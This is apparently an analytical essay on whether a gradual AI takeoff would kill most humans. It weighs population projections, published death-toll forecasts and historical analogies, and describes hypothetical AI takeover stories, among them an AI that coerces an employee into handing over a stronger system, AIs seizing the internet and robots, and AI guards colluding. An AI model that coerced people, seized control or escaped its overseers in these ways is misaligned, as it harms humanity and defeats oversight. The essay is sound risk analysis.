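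Someone who cared only about survival might accept that danger, since a tyrant could keep everyone alive. A single authority that had a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny but removed every other risk might look better than a 1 percent yearly risk, which compounds to 39 percent over 50 years. But nobody knows the real figures, and a tyranny with superhuman police could be just as hard to undo as an AI takeover. A world government would have no rivals that could defeat it in war or give it a better example to copy.

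An authority with narrower powers might be safer, such as one that inspects chip factories and large data centres and leaves everything else to ordinary governments. But an authority that can inspect and shut down every large computer already has much of the power needed to rule the world, so people would still have to stop it from expanding its role.

Arnold replied to the commenter that nobody should build an all-powerful benevolent AI until people know vastly more, perhaps after finding ways to increase human intelligence. His requirements are hard to meet together because gaining enough wisdom could take decades, while he thinks unfriendly AIs might take control within a few years of the start of a takeoff. People would probably have to slow AI down a great deal to have enough time, but his scenario assumes that they can't agree to stop it.

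Arnold briefly considers spreading people out instead of giving one authority control. Humanity could send human uploads to every star before expansionist AIs appeared, perhaps with a ten-year head start, so that one disaster would be less likely to destroy them all. He doesn't believe there would be that much time, and he fears wars with the AIs that followed and terrible cruelty by some settlers towards simulated minds. The plan also wouldn't help the biological people left on Earth.

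## How many people would die, and when?

Arnold expects most biological humans to die within 10 to 80 years of a smooth takeoff. Many of them would die in that time anyway, so his claim means little without an estimate of deaths from ordinary causes.

*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* (Visic) reproduces the UN's projection of 8.3 billion people in July 2026, half of them younger than about 31. The UN (2024) puts life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. These figures are enough for a rough estimate. The ranges in the table cover both constant death rates and death rates that fall by 1 percent a year at every age.

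| Years from now | People now alive who will have died | Population if nobody has another child | Population if each woman has one child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8–9% | 7.6 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 30 | 28–31% | 5.7–5.9 billion | 7.4–7.6 billion |
| 50 | 52–58% | 3.5–4.0 billion | 5.8–6.3 billion |
| 80 | 87–94% | 0.5–1.1 billion | 2.9–3.7 billion |

Women now have slightly more than two children on average. There were 647 million children under five in 2024 (Liu 2024, *How many children under 5 worldwide?*), which implies about 130 million births a year. In the last column, births drop at once to about 60 million a year. The UN (2024) instead projects that the population will grow to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

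About nine in ten people now alive would die within 80 years even if nobody built advanced AI, so over that period Arnold's claim has to be about people born later. If women averaged one child each, the population would more than halve in 80 years without any killing.

Low birth rates would shrink the population much too slowly to meet the shorter dates. With one child per woman, the population would take about 70 years to halve. Even if nobody had another child, half of the people alive now would still be alive in about 45 years. Arnold also writes, in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, that the result will probably sadden most people living today within their natural lifespan. Since half of them have no more than about 45 years left, this deadline is considerably earlier than 80 years.

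For half of today's population to die within ten years, something other than ordinary causes would have to kill about 3.4 billion people. Over 30 years, that number falls to about 1.7 billion, because ordinary causes would kill more people in that time. *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems* (Bradshaw and Brook, 2014) puts the combined deaths from both world wars and the Spanish flu at 131 million, or about 5 percent of the world's population at the end of the Second World War.

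AI could also change the baseline for counting deaths. If it cured most diseases of old age, people who would otherwise have died in their eighties might live much longer. A takeoff that left them without the cures would then result in billions more deaths than a good one, even though the death rate had not risen.

### Why populations usually recover

Bradshaw and Brook projected the world's population under several policies and disasters. In one scenario, the average number of children per woman fell from 2.37 in 2013 to one in 2045, and the population fell to 3.45 billion by 2100. In another, a disaster killed 2 billion people over five years from 2056, and the population in 2100 was still about 8.4 billion. In a scenario where 6 billion people died from 2041 onwards, 5.1 billion were alive in 2100.

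The recovery depends on the assumption that fertility doubles after the disaster and then slowly returns to normal. Bradshaw and Brook call this choice arbitrary and possibly exaggerated. It would be a poor assumption if machines had taken over the farmland, because survivors couldn't feed a larger generation. A population that could recover from an ordinary war might therefore never recover from the same number of deaths after people had lost control of the economy.

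A world without births would also age quickly. After 50 years, about half of the remaining people would be over 65. Global Issues' *The Worldwide Demographic Ageing Transformation* (2025) puts the world's actual share at 10 percent in 2025, with 16 percent expected by 2050. A population that old would need machines to grow its food and nurse it, and if the machines stopped, it could die out much faster than the table shows.

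### Five ways to kill almost everyone

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover faster deaths. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which leaves out extinction through falling births. They classify omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention came from a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI. Every possible omnicide fits somewhere in this scheme, which makes it a useful checklist. They illustrate each type with a story but don't estimate how likely any of them is.

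The unintentional story is the closest to Arnold's scenario. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and soon make up most consumers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering fields with solar panels, so food runs short. Machines kill the people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. The story depends on human voters letting robots outnumber them, which they could refuse while still a majority. However, machines could take the land without votes if governments had stopped caring who lost it.

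In the story about states, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose from war. Leaders programme drone fleets to attack whenever a rival crosses a set line. One counterattack crosses another line and sets off the next, and leaders who try to stop this look weak. Past wars usually ended when one side ran short of soldiers or the will to fight, but here the machines can keep fighting after most of their own country's people are dead.

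In the company story, robotics firms that can defend themselves come into conflict with their governments. One firm secretly develops a deadly germ and a vaccine for its staff, releases the germ, and tries to bargain with the vaccine. The bargaining fails, and the pandemic kills most people within months. In another story, small groups that want humanity to go extinct rehearse their attack in a detailed simulation until they have removed the mistakes that would normally make it fail.

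These three stories don't require an AI takeover, so they fit a smooth takeoff well. They also lead more naturally to most people dying than to extinction. The firm's own staff have the vaccine, and neither a war nor a germ would easily reach every remote or well-protected group. The survivors' fate would depend on whether they could still grow food and rebuild.

In the final story, AIs do take over. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more capable system, and the two AIs seize the internet and many robots. Some people side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows. The survivors lead pleasant lives until the AIs have enough robots to run the economy alone. Then the AIs use the biosphere, including the people, as fuel and building material. People who survived a takeover might therefore still be dead 20 years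 later.

Failed takeovers can kill people too. Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's notes that weaker AIs might have to kill more people to feel secure, and that if there are many rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI might spare people because it temporarily needed human allies. In Arnold's scenario, defences stop every takeover attempt, but some attempts may do great damage before they are stopped.

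Unwanted uploading would add to Arnold's count without leaving any survivors who need food. If copying a brain took one machine a day, uploading 8.3 billion people would take almost 23 years with a million machines and just over two years with ten million.

### Who would be among the dead

Most people could die even if the leading AI countries looked after all their own citizens. By Visic's figures, the United States and China together have about 21 percent of the world's population, while Asia and Africa have 78 percent. If states supported only their own people and others could no longer earn a living or defend their land, billions could die while people in the richest countries continued to live comfortably.

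The people with the most years to lose tend to live in poorer countries. The median age is 19.5 in Africa and 43.1 in Europe, so a disaster 40 years from now would cut short the lives of a much larger share of today's Africans than of today's Europeans. Neither a global average nor a forecast limited to human extinction shows this difference.

### The estimates

Few people have put numbers on any of this. The best-known guesses have different conditions and deadlines.

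| Forecaster | Condition | Estimate | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Misaligned AIs have taken over | About 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction | 300 years for extinction |
| A critic on LessWrong | AIs have taken over | About 89% of people die on average | None given |
| Christiano, 2023 | None | 20% chance that most people die | 10 years after AI makes human labour obsolete |
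| Critch | None | 85% chance that everyone dies | 2050 |

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, but he shows enough of his reasoning to check. The first of his three causes of death is industrial expansion. He gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have a slight motive to spare people, and about an 85 percent chance that this motive would be enough, after allowing for AIs that care a lot. That leaves a 28 percent chance that people aren't spared, which he lowers to 25 percent because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. The 25 percent consists of a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and a 10 percent chance that a large share do. After adding cases in which industry kills a smaller share, he expects about 30 percent of people to die from this cause.

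The second cause is the takeover itself. If industry doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover to kill a quarter of them on average, and he gives it a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The third is AIs that actively want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to death. He gives this an 8 percent chance of killing many people and a 4 percent chance of killing everyone.

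If the three causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78 percent. That gives a 22 percent chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the cases without extinction, he estimates that 35 percent of people die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 25 percent plus 35 percent of the remaining 75, or about 51 percent.

Only part of this sum applies to a smooth takeoff. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the deal, as well as worlds where digital minds descended from humans hold a good share of the power. Both are common features of gradual scenarios. If nobody seized power, there would be no deaths from the takeover itself, though wars and failed takeover attempts might kill people instead. His figures for industrial expansion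 are more relevant, but they also assume that people have already lost power.

The critic on LessWrong thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He thinks people would fight rather than wait passively while industry boiled the oceans, and either they would win early or the AIs would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

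He gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny number alive as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If half of the people die in the middle group, the average share of people killed across the two deadlier groups is 33 out of 37, or 89 percent. He appears to get his figure this way. The calculation is correct only if every takeover kills more than 1 percent of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the average would fall to 70 percent.

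The comparison with airliners is also weak for a smooth takeoff. Everyone on a plane hits the ground at the same moment, but countries would have different AIs, defences and food supplies, so one region might starve while another stayed rich. The critic's argument about resistance is better, because people do notice when they are losing their land. But he assumes they would recognise the danger while they could still fight, and if they lost power gradually, there might be no obvious moment to start.

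### Forecasts without a takeover

Christiano's 20 percent estimate includes 11 percentage points for deaths from an AI takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 percent, so he expected about half of takeovers to kill most people. This agrees with Greenblatt's average, but the two know each other's arguments well, so the agreement adds little evidence. Christiano also warned that his numbers changed from day to day and were precise to only half a significant figure.

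He put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI much higher, at 46 percent. That includes all 22 points for takeovers, 9 for the other deaths, and 15 for disasters such as a permanent dystopia or society driving itself mad. Most people are still alive in more than half of these cases, though the figure is sometimes quoted as a chance of death. The critic's 29 percent has a similar but smaller problem, because it combines extinction with outcomes in which a few people survive in captivity.

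Critch's 85 percent has two parts. He gives a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human ability and go extinct as a result. The other 50 points are for industrial dehumanization. He expects most of this second danger to become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

The gradual part of Critch's estimate is the most relevant to Arnold's claim, and it is more pessimistic than it looks. Critch adds its 50 percentage points to the 35 for the first danger, so they apply only to worlds that survive that danger. Those worlds have a total probability of 65 percent, so he implies a 77 percent chance (50/65) of extinction by 2050 if humanity survives the first danger.

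Christiano's figures imply a very different estimate, about a 15 percent chance that most people die in the first ten years. This assumes that systems people build themselves don't take over, and that half of the takeovers by later systems, which AIs build, kill most people. Christiano gave takeover a 22 percent chance, with 15 points from the first kind of system and 7 from the second, and gave most people dying for other reasons a 9 percent chance. Ruling out the first kind of takeover leaves 85 of the original 100 points. Most people die in 12.5 of those, 3.5 from takeover and 9 from other causes. Arnold could accept this estimate and still expect most people to die in the decades after the first ten years.

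Critch's dates leave little time for the physical changes that would kill people. If full automation arrived in 2030 and energy use doubled every two years after the slow start described earlier, waste heat wouldn't reach a dangerous 10 percent of absorbed sunlight until around 2051. Machines could take most of the farmland about a decade before that, and pollution or war could also kill people sooner. But for everyone to die by 2050, these causes would have to kill even people who had stored food or moved to places of no use to industry.

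Critch and Christiano disagree mostly because they expect people to behave differently after the first dangerous years. Critch thinks the minority who accept humanity's replacement will keep the process going. Christiano gives more weight to deaths from war and terrorism, which have never come close to killing most people. Neither can point to an automated economy in which growth has conflicted with supporting a large human population.

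## How would people live if they were outcompeted but survived?

Greenblatt estimates that, on average, half of today's people would survive an AI takeover. Their lives could take very different forms. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect one another's property. In another, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve. People might be equally comfortable in both, but in the second they would have only the freedoms the AI allowed.

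The table compares six arrangements.

| Form of survival | What people would have | What they could still decide | Who could end it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Shares, land and the income from them | What to buy and where to live | Whoever enforces property law | Courts that treat small human owners like large AI ones |
| Dependants | A regular payment | How to spend it | Whoever pays | Votes, or the payer's goodwill |
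| A protected Earth | A liveable planet and its sunlight | Most local matters | The powers that control the space around it | An agreement that each new generation of AIs keeps |
| Small numbers, kept as people keep animals | Food, shelter and care | Very little, perhaps not even whether to have children | The keeper | The keeper's fondness or curiosity |
| Uploads and people merged with machines | Longer lives and faster minds | A great deal, if they own the computers they run on | Whoever controls those computers | Cheap computing, and laws that count them as persons |
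| Defended settlements | A region and everything in it | Anything inside the border | A stronger attacker, or the settlement's own guards | Weapons that stop or deter every attacker |

### Comfort on a tiny share

Owners and dependants could live equally well, but whoever paid the dependants could cut their income without breaking any property law.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could have excellent lives on a tiny share of the world's resources. A superintelligence that had decided to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly, since good medicine and infrastructure would use only part of the resources it had already given people. People would lose the chance to become as capable as the strongest AIs, because that would take far more matter and energy than they had. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, their civilisation would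 also have to shrink or end sooner than one with a larger share.

The essay also argues that people need not end up like chickens on a factory farm. Farmers profit from the chickens, which suffer as a side effect of producing food cheaply. Mature superintelligences would have no use for people, and so no such reason to mistreat them. But they would also lack the usual reason conquerors keep their subjects alive, which is that the subjects are useful.

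In the long run, this balance seems less fragile than one reader suggested. The reader called it very fragile because people would die out if AIs valued them a little less and would have a real share of power if AIs valued them a little more. But by Greenblatt's figures, AIs' concern for people could vary about a millionfold, from a billionth to a thousandth, without people dying out or gaining much power. The balance would be much more delicate in the early decades, when feeding everyone could take several percent of world output.

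### A protected Earth

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By 2036, robots mine and manufacture in special zones without people. Skyscrapers with shopping malls inside, called arcologies, stand in open country. The other 99 percent of the world is a preserve where Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025, and most of the robot economy is moving into space.

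*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a reply on LessWrong, asks how this could happen so quickly. Natural preserves now cover about 18 percent of the globe, and the world is struggling to reach 30 percent by 2030. If people moved to arcologies because they couldn't afford to live anywhere else, the places they left would decay unless somebody mended the roofs and managed the wildlife. If somebody planned the move, they would have to decide whose neighbourhood became a warehouse and what to do about people who refused to leave. A market would probably preserve the richest communities.

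A reader replied that advanced AI would need at most 1 percent of Earth's surface, and probably far less. At 10 watts per square metre, solar farms on 1 percent of the surface would yield about 50 terawatts, or two and a half times humanity's current energy use. If industry started from today's energy use and kept doubling, it would outgrow this supply during its second doubling. The preserve would therefore last only if industry moved to space early, found a more compact source of energy or stopped growing.

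*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving Earth or the whole solar system for humans forever. People who fear for their own survival can't think clearly about what should fill the rest of the universe, and a guaranteed home would remove that fear. The reachable universe may contain a septillion star systems (1 followed by 24 zeros), so giving up one would be a small sacrifice. But *Sanctuary for Humans* assumes that people have succeeded at AI safety and can make this promise to themselves, whereas in Arnold's scenario they would need AIs to make it.

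The essay also says that if digital people live equally good lives on far fewer resources, a future full of them could be thousands or millions of times better than one full of biological humans. An AI that accepted this might see the sanctuary as a waste of space and break the promise. A rule protecting Earth would therefore have to bind even AIs that wanted to break it for altruistic reasons.

### Pets and copies

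The commenter on Arnold's post who compared superintelligence to cancer thinks the best people can hope for is to live as house pets. A family may adore its dog, but it doesn't consult the dog about sterilising it or buying a new house. If the family has to move to the city for work and the only good flats forbid pets, the dog can lose its home even though the family still loves it. The commenter also expects owners to vary in quality and to breed people to be more pleasing.

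AIs that kept humans alive would also choose what to preserve. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentioned that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's engines raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. An AI might do the same with a stored scan of someone's brain, which may not be what that person wanted. In the comments, the essay's author suggests that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone alive today die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

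People might avoid this dependence by becoming more like AIs. Arnold thinks ordinary humans will die off unless they alter themselves enough to keep up. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that merging with AI will become possible only after AIs have solved the technical problems. Even then, according to the essay, it would appeal to only a few eccentric rich people and leave them almost as far behind AIs as everyone else.

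Uploads would have larger advantages. Readers of *Sanctuary for Humans* point out that an upload could run faster, copy itself, and add memory without surgery. But its competitors could do all this too, and they wouldn't have to preserve a human personality while redesigning themselves. Copying also wouldn't help an upload earn a living, because its copies would compete with one another for the same work.

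An uploaded person would depend on their computer even more than a pet depends on its owner, because whoever controlled it could pause, alter or duplicate them. Uploads would be safe only if they owned the hardware and could protect it.

### Could people defend a region?

A commenter told Arnold that outcompeted people could survive in a region that can't be conquered, and added that its defences needn't be unbeatable if the region isn't worth the trouble of taking. An unconquerable region would need very different defences from one that isn't worth taking.

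Suppose people hold Earth and live on the sunlight that reaches it, while a single attacker has the rest of the Sun's output, about 2.2 billion times as much. If people spend a tenth of their income on weapons that last 20 years, their stock of weapons is worth two years' income. To withstand an attack that used one year of the attacker's income, each unit of resources in defence would have to stop about a billion units in attack, which is far more than any known defence can do.

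It would be far easier to make Earth not worth attacking. An attacker that wanted only Earth's income for the next 20 years would spend more than it gained as long as each unit of defence took more than 10 units to overcome. For a thousand years of income, the ratio would have to be over 500, so patient AIs would be harder to deter. An attacker might also accept a loss to eliminate a possible rival.

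People would sometimes be safer with several attackers than with one. If two AIs would each rather leave Earth to people than let the other have it, either might help people defend it against the other. But that protection would end if the AIs agreed to divide Earth between them, as European powers did with Africa.

Secure borders would not be enough to protect people. AIs that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could freeze Earth without entering human territory, so people would need either an enforceable right to sunlight or enough fusion power to replace it. People could also lose their territory peacefully, by selling it piece by piece to buyers who were much better at bargaining.

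People could not run the defence themselves if attackers thought thousands of times faster than people. An attack might be over before a human commander understood the first report. AIs would have to choose the targets and fire the weapons. They would also have to keep improving, since an attacker would soon overwhelm outdated guards.

Guards like these could take the region for themselves. People could have several AIs watch one another, but the AIs might fail together or collude. People could be outcompeted and survive, as the commenter rightly says, but they could count on surviving only if their guards stayed loyal through many redesigns. Arnold's scenario assumes that nobody knows how to ensure that.

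### What happened to the horses

Horses are a popular comparison because machines replaced them in living memory. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), and had fallen to 3.3 million by 1958. The number of farm tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to almost 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

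The decline got faster. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that numbers on farms fell by 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, by 46 percent over the next ten years and by 57 percent over the eight after that. The time it would take the population to halve therefore dropped from 24 years to 11, and then to under seven. Horses off the farm declined sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

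Many of the horses and mules that later disappeared from farms were killed. The share that went into pet food and other animal food rose from 6 percent in 1940 to almost half by 1956. But some farmers kept animals they hardly needed. Two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

Horses also lost the land that fed them. A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 but 5 million in 1960, and used most of the freed land to grow crops for people. A worker would be in a similar position if his wage no longer covered the cost of the land needed to feed him.

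Horses survived after they lost their economic use. A 1999 government survey found 5.3 million horses and related animals, slightly more than the year before. Many Americans now keep them for riding, sport and company, which supports the idea that a species can survive as a luxury.

Horses owned nothing, couldn't vote or organise, and had no influence over the design of the tractor. Most importantly, farmers controlled their breeding and could shrink the herd by raising fewer foals, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. People also live about three times as long as horses. If the human population fell by 87 percent over as many lifetimes as the horse population did, the decline would take nearly 120 years, longer than even Arnold's outer limit.

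### Apes and earlier humans

Arnold's commenter says chimpanzees and gorillas survive in tiny numbers partly because they didn't compete too directly with our ancestors, and partly because people would be sad to lose the last ones. By rough estimates, a few hundred thousand of each live in the wild, compared with over 8 billion people. Both have lost much of their forest, mostly over the past century. They still run their own groups, but governments decide where the reserves end and whether a road goes through them.

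Endangered apes can recover when people pay to protect them. Mountain gorillas, which rangers guard closely, have increased from about 600 in the late 1980s to just over 1,000. Many other ape populations are still shrinking, although protecting them would cost a negligible share of world income. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people neglect species mainly when it's hard to notice the harm, coordinate a response or tolerate the damage the animals do. Superintelligences might find all of this easy. The apes are therefore better evidence of how people neglect weaker creatures than of how a more capable guardian would treat them.

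Earlier human species are a worse precedent, because none survives. The same commenter writes that *Homo erectus* died out a little over 100,000 years ago while competing with smarter relatives. But its last known fossils come from Java, where the climate was changing and there is no firm evidence that modern humans had arrived by then. Competition is a more plausible cause of the extinction of the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago after sharing Europe with modern humans for perhaps a few thousand years.

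A disadvantage too small to notice could have been enough to eliminate the Neanderthals. If 10,000 of them had dwindled to none over 4,000 years, their population would have shrunk by only about 0.2 percent a year. They lost all their territory and whatever self-rule they had. Most people outside Africa still carry around 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, which is a kind of survival by merging, but it would have been little comfort to the Neanderthals.

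None of these species created its successor, and as far as anyone knows, none could make a treaty with it. People can try to choose what AIs want and bargain with them before the AIs become too strong.

### Peoples who lost their land

Native Americans could make treaties but still lost almost all their land. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares tribes' earliest documented lands in what is now the contiguous United States with their lands today. The loss is 98.9 percent if land shared by several tribes is counted once for each of them, and 93.9 percent if this overlap is left out. About 42 percent of the tribes have no recognised land, and the rest have on average 2.6 percent of the area they once had.

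The government forced tribes to move an average of 239 kilometres. Their present lands are hotter and drier than their old ones and less likely to lie above valuable oil and gas. Farrell and colleagues found mixed results for farming quality.

Native Americans recovered their numbers within about a century, but not their land. Estimates for the same area before Europeans arrived mostly range from about 2 million to over 5 million people. The 1900 census counted roughly 240,000 Native Americans, and in 2020, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, including people who also gave another race.

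Many tribes also kept some self-rule. They deal with the federal government as nations and run their own governments, though Congress can limit their powers. Legal recognition didn't stop the United States from using law to take their land. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into private plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. By a widely quoted estimate, tribes lost 90 million acres through this policy. *Dams and Tribal Land Loss in the United States* describes how reservoirs later flooded more tribal land.

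Arnold's other examples had different outcomes. European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914, but most of the continent was independent again by the mid-1970s. Colonial rule killed enormous numbers of people in some places, including the Congo, yet Africa's total population grew during the 20th century. China lost Hong Kong after trying to stop the opium trade, but China itself never became a colony, and it got Hong Kong back after 155 years.

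One likely reason for the difference is what the stronger side wanted. Settlers in North America wanted land, and could farm it without the people who lived there. Colonial rulers in most of Africa wanted crops, minerals, taxes and soldiers, so they needed Africans to provide them. That dependence gave Africans a means of resisting colonial rule, though it didn't make that rule kind. AIs with robot workers would be more like the settlers, because they wouldn't need human labor.

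The comparison with colonisation is too gloomy in some ways. Infectious diseases killed a large part of the Native population, and the colonists had not been trained to care about the people they displaced, as AIs might be. It is too hopeful in others, because colonisers and colonised were the same species. The weaker side could learn to use the stronger side's weapons, laws and moral ideas within a generation, whereas people might never catch up with AIs that way.

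### What would make survival last

Legal standing would let people challenge a loss before it became permanent. It would help most if people and AIs relied on the same courts, since separate laws for humans, like those for reservations, would be easier to change. Uploads would need legal personhood to own even the computers they ran on.

People would also be safer if AIs needed something from them. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when this is true. Some AIs in the model spend resources on helping people, and others spend everything on copying themselves. Copies of one AI share software and data centres, so a single failure can disable many at once. If people repair the helpful AIs first, helping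 people insures an AI against such failures, and selection can favour helpfulness.

This protection disappears if people can't tell which AIs have helped them, or if AIs can repair themselves well enough. Judging AIs also takes effort, and everyone benefits from it, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for people to survive. In the model, AIs that can't repair themselves never drive people to extinction, because fewer people means fewer repairs and therefore fewer AIs. This result comes from equations and may not hold for real AIs, but it gives people a good reason to keep doing some essential repairs themselves.

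*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes another kind of dependence. If people can move between rival AIs, an AI that steals too much drives them away and loses future income. If they can't leave, they can threaten to produce only what they need to live on, leaving no surplus to steal. Both threats work only while people produce something that AIs want, so they would be most useful early in a takeoff and nearly worthless once robots could do everything better.

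People might not notice when that point came. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an AI takeover, the survivors no longer have the power to investigate security matters, so they don't notice that the AIs are building a robot economy. The story begins with a war rather than a smooth takeoff, but people who had gradually given up oversight could be just as unaware.

People would also need weapons that their rulers or guardians couldn't switch off, which would be hard to arrange if AIs ran the weapons. Even weapons too weak to win a war could help, as rulers' fear of revolt helped people in some oil states.

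Control over their own numbers may be the easiest of these conditions to overlook. A guardian could end humanity without hurting anyone by limiting births. But if people lived on a fixed total income, population growth of 1 percent a year would halve each person's share in about 70 years. Somebody would eventually have to limit births or let people become poor, and it matters a great deal whether people make that choice themselves.

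People could also die out by choosing to have too few children, even if nobody took their food or land. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average, when about 2.1 would keep the population steady, and a generation lasts 30 years. A population of 8.3 billion would then fall to about 290 million in 300 years and 10 million in 600. People who still ran their own society could notice the decline and try to reverse it, but people kept as pets would depend on their keepers wanting more of them.

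## Would survival without control be a catastrophe?

Philosophers use the term existential catastrophe for an event that ruins humanity's whole future, which could happen without anyone dying. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares two well-known definitions. Bostrom's covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, because extinction would destroy that potential too.

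*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives three forms this loss could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can end. A future in which people lived comfortably under AIs would fit none of these neatly. Humanity would have lost nearly all its potential, but people's lives wouldn't be terrible. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, comes closer to this case. It mentions the story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. Ord treats this as an attempt at utopia that goes terribly wrong.

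Whether people have lost their potential also depends on what "potential" means. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of a future worth 100 points and otherwise gets nothing. If AIs then take control and the chance of that future falls to 1 percent, the best possible future is still worth 100 points, but the expected value has dropped from 50 to 1. Greaves uses a similar example, a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of falling, to argue that potential has to mean something like expected value. Under that definition, people could suffer an existential catastrophe and, with luck, still recover from it.

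Christiano distinguishes dying from having a bad future. He thinks a world governed by AIs that don't share human values might not be terrible, but he expects it to be pretty bad on average, and humanity would have given up control over its destiny. He also distinguishes between dying from AI and dying soon afterwards from something else, though he isn't sure most people would find that distinction comforting.

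Many people would refuse to call a comfortable life a catastrophe. One forum commenter points out that confining humanity to the Solar System, when some 4 billion galaxies are within reach, would meet Bostrom's definition, although nobody owns those galaxies now or counts on getting them. Most people compare the future with what they already have, so they see failing to gain a galaxy as very different from dying. This is a good objection to counting the galaxies as a loss, but a weaker objection to counting control as one, because people control Earth now and would lose that control.

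### Two outcomes compared

In outcome A, eight billion people live well forever on a billionth of the resources within reach, but have no say over the rest. By the commenter's figure, that billionth is four galaxies. In outcome B, nine in ten people die and the 800 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in the mid-18th century, regain control of everything.

B is not an existential catastrophe under either definition, because the survivors could still build a great future. Nobody dies in A, but it is probably an existential catastrophe unless the AIs do something good with their share.

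Someone who counts only people now alive will almost certainly prefer A. In B, 7.2 billion people die, and if they lose an average of 40 years each, that is almost 290 billion years of life. For B to be better, each survivor would have to gain more than nine times as much from regaining control as each victim lost by dying. The AIs in A might soon kill everyone, but A would still lead to fewer expected deaths unless the chance of that was above 90 percent.

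Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live may far prefer B. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. In A, people could support a billionth of that number, or 10<sup>49</sup>. If the survivors in B had only a one in a million chance of filling the universe with good lives, the expected number would be 10<sup>52</sup>, a thousand times as many. The deaths would barely affect the total, since at 1 percent growth a year the population would return to eight billion in about 230 years.

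However, this calculation leaves out what the AIs do with the rest of the universe in A. Suppose AIs produce a fraction *v* of the welfare that people could produce by using the same resources well, and the survivors in B have a chance *p* of using them well. The billionth that people keep in A hardly affects the comparison, so A is better whenever *v* is greater than *p*. For example, if the survivors have an even chance of success, A is better if the AIs produce more than half the welfare that people could. If the AIs fill their galaxies with machines that feel nothing, *v* is zero, and if they fill them with suffering, *v* is negative, so B is better in both cases.

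Someone who wants each person to run their own life should prefer A, where people can still manage their own homes, towns and perhaps even galaxies, to B, where 7.2 billion people are dead. Self-government favours B only if it matters a great deal that humanity as a whole decides its future. Ord seems to care about this, since he writes that humanity controls its own fate while chimpanzees don't.

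But no single body has ever made decisions for humanity, and most people have almost no influence over where the world is heading. In A, they would mostly lose the chance that their descendants would have some influence. People have often accepted deaths in wars of independence, though rarely the deaths of anything like nine in ten of their own population.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres holds, with some qualifications, an "equivalence view", on which only the process can be bad. On this view, a disaster that killed everyone would be terrible because of the suffering and early deaths, but the absence of people afterwards would harm nobody. On "further-loss views", that absence is also bad, and often far worse than the deaths.

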